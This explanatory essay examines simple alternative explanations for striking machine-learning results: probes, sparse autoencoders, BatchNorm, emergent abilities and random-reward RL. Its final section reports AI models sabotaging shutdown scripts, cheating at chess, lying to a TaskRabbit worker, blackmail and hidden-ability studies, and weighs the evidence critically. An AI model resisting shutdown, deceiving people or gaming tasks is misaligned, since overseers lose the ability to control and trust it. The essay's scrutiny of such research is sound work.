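People still use selectivity, and some read too much into it. High selectivity at most makes memorisation a less likely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes it as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. A truth probe that relied on the word "not" could still have high selectivity, because it would do well on the real task and badly on random labels.

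A better control is designed around a particular boring explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. For the control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. Position could then not explain any difference between the real and control scores, yet all 50 probes in the main comparison still did better on the real labels.

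### Why sparse autoencoders looked so promising

Probes find only what researchers have already thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a way round this.

Researchers would like to understand activations one number at a time, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at once. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It has two parts. The *encoder* takes a list of activations **x** and decides how strongly each of its *features* is present:

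**z** = *f*(*W***x** + **b**)

Here *W* and **b** are numbers the SAE learns, and *f* sets most of the results to zero. The *decoder* then gives each feature a direction **d** and adds them up to rebuild the activations:

**x̂** = *z*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*m*</sub>**d**<sub>*m*</sub> + a constant

In the standard design, training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

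‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*m*</sub>)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the SAE for using features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some newer designs limit the number of active features instead. *TopK*, for example, keeps only the strongest *k* for each input.

For example, an SAE with three possible directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly by using the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or by using only the third with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours using only the third direction. That is helpful if the network uses that direction for one concept. But if two separate concepts happened to occur together, training would still favour a single feature, much as Lombrozo's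 participants preferred a single disease.

People had good reason to be excited about the results. Nobody tells an SAE which concepts to find, but early work, including *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), found features that people could recognise, such as ones for DNA sequences or legal terms. Researchers then applied SAEs to much larger models. An arbitrary way of dividing up the activations seemed unlikely to produce such tidy categories, so the features looked like the network's own concepts.

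An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers also automated the scoring. One language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. Accurate predictions give the feature a high interpretability score.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

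In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE would find equally interpretable features in a network without any learned concepts. They trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of them, including the models before any training.

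In many settings the interpretability scores were similar, especially for the largest models. The score fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the scoring method didn't give high scores to everything.

The features themselves differed, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words or parts of words. Features from random networks tended to respond to just one or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as would be expected if they stood for more abstract ideas. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so it can get an excellent score even if the network has learned nothing about days of the week.

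One could reply that the SAEs described the random networks accurately. Language already has the kind of structure SAEs detect. For example, "serendipitous" is a rare word with a definite meaning, and a random network can pass on the information that it is present. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might be faithfully describing this simple processing. If so, the features are real but reflect the text, and a researcher who calls them the network's learned concepts is mistaken about where they came from.

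Other results are more favorable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and the gap between trained and random networks was also larger in their own smallest models. In another study, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess than in random ones. Useful chess concepts such as a knight fork don't correspond to a single symbol in the input, so a random network may have less meaningful structure to pass on from its input.

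### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used the opposite approach. They kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE, in three ways:

- *Frozen decoder*: each feature's direction is random and never changes, but the encoder can still learn when to use it.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine when a feature responds are random, but the SAE can learn its direction and how strong the response must be.
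- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

If ordinary SAEs score well because they learn meaningful features, these versions should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues report that these versions nearly matched ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for *sparse probing* and 0.73 against 0.72 for *causal editing*.

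Sparse probing picks the feature that best tracks a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it predicts the concept. Causal editing replaces some of one word's features with another word's. For example, researchers might try to change a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that people there speak French. The causal editing score is the average of how often the intended change happens and how often everything else stays the same.

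These headline figures use the best of the three versions for each test, and no single version matched the ordinary SAE on all of them. The gaps are often small, but the ordinary SAE did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on sparse probing and causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A soft-frozen direction can be written as 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, so it can move from almost no similarity to a concept to a similarity of about 0.6. For comparison, two random directions in the model Korznikov and colleagues used typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. They calculate that there is essentially no chance that any of the decoder's directions could reach a similarity of 0.8 with a given concept, but a direction can be useful without getting that close.

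The researchers also tried stricter limits on this movement. For one design on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, they got these results:

| How far the directions can move | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary SAE) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
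| Similarity to start at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Cannot move (frozen decoder) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

*Explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE can rebuild, fell steadily as the limits got stricter. Causal editing barely changed at first, but was much worse once the directions couldn't move at all. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it never makes the intended change and always leaves everything else alone. The frozen decoder improved on that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the ordinary SAE did. These results support the reply that the soft-frozen version still learns something useful within its limits.

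On sparse probing, however, guessing scores 0.50, and the frozen decoder reached 0.67, or 0.69 with random directions drawn to match the overall spread of the real activations. The SAE had 73,728 features, so one of them was likely to track sentiment or another concept fairly well. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the network's own concepts.

The interpretability result also needs care, because the score measures whether someone can predict when a feature will be active. That depends on the encoder, which was fully trained in the soft-frozen version. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. That is more than one might expect from random weights, but the rest scored well below the ordinary SAE's average of 0.90.

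Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct total number of features and the correct number to use per example. When some features were much more common than others, as seems likely in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. These three designs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rest.

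The fourth design, TopK, did much better, recovering 43% of the features in this test and 99.9% in an easier one where all features were equally common. So SAEs can sometimes recover the true features, but researchers can't tell from explained variance whether an SAE has done so. On the easier test, another design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

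Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's success depended on the artificial setup, since its frozen versions were again competitive on real activations. That doesn't follow, because if the usual scores can't distinguish good features from bad ones, similar scores can't show that TopK's features are bad. TopK also did best on a separate artificial test with correlated features, though it didn't recover them perfectly there either. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs in general.

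### Whether SAEs beat simpler methods

Another test of SAEs is whether they help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on ordinary activations. They chose conditions in which good features should have been especially helpful, such as having few examples or many wrong labels. SAEs won on some individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results.

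*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared ways of steering language models towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) weren't competitive. SAEs also detected concepts less well than simple methods, such as taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAEs did, and the team then made SAE research a lower priority. In a summary of his interview with Nanda, who leads the team, Wiblin writes that probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the wording got past the model's usual refusals. He adds that making SAEs for one family of models took the team 20 petabytes of storage and about as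 much computing power as training GPT-3.

Some of these failures may come from how people used the SAEs. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov point out that a feature can respond to a concept without having much effect on the model's output. When they chose features for their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labelled examples. This weakens the case against using SAEs for steering, but it doesn't show that they are any better at detecting harmful requests.

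All these tasks also involve a concept that someone has already named. A researcher can train a probe for harmfulness only if she has thought of harmfulness and has examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the difference between known and unknown concepts explains much of the disagreement. SAEs may be poor at finding or changing a known concept but good at suggesting concepts nobody had considered.

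The best-known example is a competition at Anthropic in which four teams tried to discover a goal that researchers had trained into a language model. Three teams succeeded. Wiblin's summary credits the win to teams with SAEs, but the paper on the competition, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), reports that the successful teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing its goal. The fourth team couldn't look inside the model or at its training data, so it lacked more than SAEs. A fairer test would compare teams whose access differed only in whether they had SAEs.

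If SAEs turn out to be good at suggesting ideas, the random baselines matter less when researchers are using them for that purpose. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements. Stumpf might have solved the Clever Hans problem sooner if something had suggested head movements to him, even alongside twenty bad ideas. He would still have needed Pfungst's blinders to find out which idea was right.

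## Simpler causes proposed for striking training results

When researchers change how they train a network and its score rises, they usually credit whatever they meant to change. But the rise may come from a side effect, a quirk of the scoring or a starting score that was too low. Critics of three well-known results proposed such causes and tested them experimentally. The critics were only partly right, and some of their explanations later came into doubt.

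### Batch normalisation

Networks usually learn from small batches of examples. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced *batch normalisation* (BatchNorm), which rescales each activation across the batch before the next layer uses it:

new activation = γ × (activation − batch average) / batch standard deviation + β

BatchNorm subtracts the batch mean from each activation, divides by the batch's standard deviation, then multiplies by γ and adds β. The network learns γ and β in training. If γ is 1 and β is 0, activations of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do activations of 102, 104 and 106. Networks with BatchNorm trained much faster than networks without it.

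Ioffe and Szegedy argued that a layer is hard to train because the layers before it also change during training, which keeps shifting the distribution of its inputs. They called this *internal covariate shift* and thought BatchNorm worked by reducing it. Most people accepted this explanation, but Lipton and Steinhardt objected that nobody had rigorously shown it, as *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) notes. Bjorck and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, added that the idea was too vague to refute easily. They also pointed to a duller precedent, known since the 1990s, that normalising a network's inputs helps training.

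In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested whether BatchNorm helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. After each BatchNorm step, they added random noise whose average and spread changed throughout training. If the explanation were right, this instability should have removed BatchNorm's benefit. But the noisy network trained about as well as one with ordinary BatchNorm, and better than one without it. Under one definition of "shift", BatchNorm might not even have been reducing it.

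Santurkar and colleagues proposed that BatchNorm helps because it makes the optimisation problem smoother. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error most steeply at that point. On a smoother error surface, that direction keeps reducing the error over a longer distance, so training can take bigger steps. They also found that other ways of normalising activations smoothed the problem at least as much as BatchNorm did.

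Later accounts mostly follow this one, but researchers haven't agreed on a complete explanation. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) includes a proof that BatchNorm has a smoothing effect, but only under certain conditions. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another, compatible proposal that, in networks with shortcuts between layers, BatchNorm makes signals follow the shorter routes early in training.

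Random noise may not be the kind of shift Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind, but nobody can check that without a more precise definition. The smoothing account also explains less than it seems to, because saying "the problem became smoother" is close to saying that it became easier to train on.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if small language models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose sharply. The exciting explanation is that something new switches on at that size.

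In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo proposed the boring explanation that the jump came from the scoring. As with the Tower of Hanoi, small error rates compound when the test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score on a ten-token answer is *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
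|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

If larger models steadily improve from 0.5 to 0.95, the middle column rises steadily too. In the last column, the score barely rises until 0.7, then climbs sharply. The jump looks even more sudden when researchers test only a few sizes of model, as *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out. A small test also exaggerates it. At 0.5 a model gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero and seem to have no ability.

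Rescoring the same answers with partial credit tests whether all-or-nothing scoring causes the sudden jumps in performance. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also produced similar jumps in image-processing networks by changing how they measured performance, which shows that scoring alone can create the pattern.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They rescored three tasks with measures that give credit for partly correct answers, and the jumps remained. But measures that give partial credit can be nonlinear too. BLEU, one of the measures they used, counts matching runs of up to four words. If each word is right independently with probability *p*, the chance of four in a row being right is *p*<sup>4</sup>, which rises from 6% to 66% as *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

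Du and colleagues (2024) argued in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a smooth measure can also mislead in the other direction. The Brier score, which Schaeffer's team used, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model knows anything about the questions. Smooth improvement of this kind could hide the point where a model starts to learn the task.

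Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. Even under continuous measures, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to a certain value, then improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the claim that the jumps vanish when the measure changes. It reports that abrupt changes remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

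*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes another boring explanation, from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

Scoring probably explains many of the jumps, but not all of them. A jump caused by scoring can still matter in practice. A computer program with one wrong token in ten may not run, so someone who needs working programs will notice a sudden improvement even if the model itself changed gradually.

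### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes several answers to a question and a program checks each one. An answer usually gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular training algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

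If one answer in four is right, its advantage is about 1.7 and the other three have advantages of about −0.6 each. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Models trained this way got much better at mathematics tests, and the natural explanation was that rewarding right answers had taught them to reason.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

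| Which answers got the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those that matched the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that matched a wrong answer the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those that put something in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

The random rewards contain no information about mathematics. A fairly good model mostly writes right answers, so most of the rewards and most of the penalties go to right answers. The two should cancel out, so the model's accuracy alone shouldn't explain why random rewards work.

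Shao and colleagues then trained eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the spurious rewards, though the OLMo models improved with correct ones. Two published methods that needed few or no correct answers also produced large gains on Qwen and often none elsewhere. Anyone who had tested such a method only on Qwen could easily have credited the gain to the method.

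The random reward began as a check on one exciting explanation, but its success led to another, that models have hidden reasoning ability which almost any training can bring out. This second explanation also had boring alternatives.

### Habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues favoured an explanation based on the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28% of those without code. (One of the paper's tables gives 35%, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers.

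This correlation might have arisen because the model used code on easier problems, so the researchers tried changing the habit directly. Making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also helped the Qwen-Math models.

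Shao and colleagues then rewarded only answers without Python. The box reward stopped working, as the code explanation predicts. But rewards for wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the whole explanation. They presented code as one example of a useful habit and mentioned avoiding repetition as another.

### Questions the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue it.

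| | Reproduced the rest exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a newer test | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, the newer test | 0% | 1.0% |

A model can't solve a problem it hasn't finished reading, so this is strong evidence that Qwen had already seen many of the MATH-500 problems. It doesn't show that this earlier exposure caused the gains from random rewards. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that even bad training helps it.

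To distinguish between these explanations, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have leaked. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined it. They concluded that the earlier gains came mainly from remembered answers.

But the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways. They were long calculations, often with answers running to many decimal places, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might have failed on them because the model's usual habits didn't help with such calculations. AIME 2025, a competition set after the models' training data ended, has problems closer to those in MATH-500. In Shao and colleagues' results, correct rewards had a clear advantage on it, while the other rewards changed the score by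 between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On AIME 2024, the random and wrong-answer rewards had each gained 10.2 points. This supports the leak explanation, though it could also mean that the later competition was harder.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports evidence from Qwen's internals that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree that contamination explains the gains, because random rewards also helped a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model. But they note that both the original Llama and the model that taught it showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their more useful comparison is with a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may have seen the same problems but failed to make similar gains, so contamination may not be enough. However, Shao and colleagues found that this smaller model also improved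 with random rewards, though more slowly.

### A starting score that was too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those in official releases and standardised tests. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low. Some models' scores after training were even lower than their starting scores in a careful test.

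A model can solve a problem but still be marked wrong if it puts the answer in the wrong place, reaches the length limit before finishing, or gets an unfamiliar prompt. Training can fix these problems without making the model better at mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat template, which puts standard text around the question. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score was close to the score it seemed to reach through training.

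In its review of *Spurious Rewards*, the technology company Graphcore roughly corrected the reported gains, using figures from an early version of the paper. The correction reduced the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to about 5, and the gain from correct rewards from 28.8 to about 15. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team also reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the question raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as the random rewards did.

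In the LessWrong discussion of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a commenter raised a good objection to these corrections. A better test might add 15 points to a model's score both before and after training, which would leave the gain unchanged. To check, researchers have to run both versions of the model through the same improved test. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but they had compared published numbers. The placeholder prompt avoids part of this problem because it raised the untrained model's score on the team's own test, but it doesn't show how the trained model would do with the same prompt.

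### A bias in the training algorithm

None of this explains why random rewards would push a model in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues attributed this to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how much each update can change a token's probability, usually to 20% up or down. If a token has a probability of 0.1, GRPO stops pushing its probability up once it passes 0.12. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so it never applies. Random rewards could therefore make a model more likely to write what it already tended to write, which for Qwen might be code or a remembered answer.

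When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, although some runs still improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the 2025 version of their paper but presented clipping as the explanation in the 2026 revision.

Chen and colleagues used the same settings and got nearly the opposite result. Scores often improved with clipping off, which is hard to reconcile with the clipping explanation, and sometimes fell with it on. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. With random rewards, however, the rest of the update mostly averages out, while a small bias can build up over hundreds of steps, so the size comparison isn't decisive.

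Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. In a group of *G* answers with *n* right ones, they calculate that random rewards reduce the push towards right answers by an average of

*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*

In this calculation, if a model gets *n* of *G* answers right, correct rewards produce a push of exactly *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. With 16 answers, the push is 4 if the model gets 8 right and 1.75 if it gets 14 right. Random rewards remove all of this push on average, however strong the model is. The formula can help explain why strong models have steadier training runs, but not why their scores rise.

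Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the algorithm more directly. With random rewards, GRPO and a related method, PPO, sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, while two other algorithms left it flat. The researchers also gave GRPO a simple choice problem with no language or reasoning, and the policy still drifted towards options it was more likely to choose at the start. So GRPO does seem to have a bias of this kind, whether or not clipping causes it.

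### Where the argument stands in 2026

These explanations can all be partly true, like Chamberlin's three causes of the Great Lakes. A biased algorithm could push a model towards its existing habits, those habits could include reciting leaked answers, and a low starting score could make the result look more impressive. *Mirage or Method?* finds that the strangest results depend on whether the model could already do the task when allowed several attempts, which fits most of these explanations.

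Another boring explanation for the wrong-answer reward results is that some of the "wrong" answers were right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were correct. They had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the checking program had made a mistake. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on answers verified to be wrong made the model less accurate. The model still earned 149% more reward than it did on clean data, because it was rewarded for mistakes it already tended to make.

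In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and one from shortly afterwards, when training on a selection of higher-quality text had begun. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Starting score | Average gain, in points | Best final score |
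|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Since the problems were new, remembered answers can't fully explain the gains. The quality of the answers can't fully explain them either, because the later version gained more from identical training. But the best runs are misleading. With random rewards, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average run in that row ended at 18%.

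Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, the score never rose above 23%. They conclude that random rewards can reveal *reachability*, or how far further training could take a model. A simpler possibility is that the model was learning to follow the instruction, which covered showing its working and formatting its final answer. If so, the starting score was again too low. Scoring the original answers with a more lenient checker would help distinguish these explanations.

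Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, consider the cause of the random-reward gains an open question. Researchers agree more that correct rewards matter. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of Qwen2.5-7B in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced the final score only from about 76% to 72%, but reversing them on half the questions, which removes all the information, stopped the model from learning. The random-reward results therefore show that a gain on an older Qwen model is poor evidence that reinforcement learning teaches anything, but they don't show that it teaches nothing.

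### Inert replacements and fair starting points

Much of the evidence in these disputes came from replacing the supposed cause with something that shouldn't work, and from measuring performance before training more carefully.

Replacing the supposed cause with something inert is often more informative than removing it, because removal can change other things, or other parts of a network can compensate. Santurkar and colleagues kept BatchNorm and removed only the stability it was supposed to provide. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the training stayed the same except that the rewards carried no information. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using uninformative rewards as a routine control.

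The replacement reward has to be inert, however. Random rewards contain no information, but GRPO can still use them to reinforce the model's old habits. Shao and colleagues also tried giving every answer a reward of zero, which does nothing. Comparing the two separates the effect of random rewards from the effect of running the program. The wrong-answer reward wasn't inert either if some of the answers it rewarded were right.

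The same model can have very different starting scores on the same test. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 41.6% on MATH-500 before training, while a study in Gupta and Joshi's review reported a starting score of 4.8%. Most of a gain from 4.8% to 42% could therefore come from learning how to take the test. The equivalent mistake with emergent abilities is to record a small model as lacking an ability when the test was too short or too strict to detect it.

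A comparison with an inert replacement, such as random rewards, can partly make up for a badly measured starting score. In the original Qwen experiment, training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4, a difference of 7.7 points. That difference would be the same if the true starting score were 65% instead of 49.4%, because both gains would shrink by the same amount. But researchers need a fairly measured starting score to tell whether the random rewards improved the model at all.

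## Claims about what models want and what they know about themselves

Some language models have disabled a script that was about to switch them off, and others have correctly reported that researchers were tampering with their activations. People readily say that the model wanted to survive, or that it looked inward and noticed something. There are also boring explanations, such as a confusing instruction in the first case or a clue in the text in the second. Choosing between these explanations is harder than it was for leaked exam questions, because researchers don't agree on what would show that a model wants something or knows its own mind.

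### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warned that research on AI *scheming* was repeating the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend.

Early attempts to teach apes sign language seemed to go well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when Terrace recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, as questioners had once cued the horse Clever Hans. One of Nim's "sentences" was a jumbled 16-sign request for an orange.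 It fitted well with the boring explanation that Nim had learned to get food sooner by signing frantically. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues make four charges against the research on scheming:

- It relies on anecdotes.
- It often lacks hypotheses and control conditions.
- It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming.
- It describes results in language that implies beliefs and desires without good grounds.

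In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. As an example of a weak control, Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it gave more wrong answers than a model told to answer correctly. The result fits the worrying theory that models hide their abilities, but it fits equally well with the theory that they follow instructions.

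They accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat at chess, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also think scheming is possible in theory, since training can reward the wrong goal and the training text contains many examples of people scheming.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers agreed with much of this, but argued that the need for controls depends on the aim. Controls are very important for estimating how *likely* a model is to misbehave, because a prompt can produce almost any behaviour, but one clear exception is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also defended words like "wants" and "believes", arguing that if a model plays a character with beliefs and goals, those words describe the character, and that the default character is the one users deal with.

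This is a good defence of single striking examples, within limits. A transcript in which a model blackmails someone proves that the model can produce blackmail, but not why it did.

*Emergent misalignment* is the finding that a model given extra training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show why tests for it need controls. They gave a small Llama model extra training on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. With a second harmless dataset, the rate was 4.5%. Separately, they rescored existing answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A 6% rate after harmful training is therefore weak evidence about the effect of that training if the study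 includes neither check.

### Models that sabotaged their own shutdown

In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research gave models a series of easy maths problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut down the computer it was running on. It could let this happen, or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs.

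Palisade then added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI reasoning models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted with or without it.

Much of the anchoring on self-preservation, the exciting explanation, seems to have happened among the audience. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* suggested that models might be developing a "survival drive". Palisade had listed survival as one of several hypotheses, and it later said the most likely cause was that reinforcement learning had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions. One of its researchers has since complained that the group never claimed a general survival motive.

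Summerfield and colleagues suggest a way to check how much of the alarm about a shutdown test comes from the story around it. Researchers could tell a model to recommend dessert A and also tell it that dessert B is better. Nobody would be frightened if the model wavered, though it would face the same sort of conflict as a model told both to finish a task and to shut down. If models disobeyed about as often in both cases, their failure to shut down would need no special explanation.

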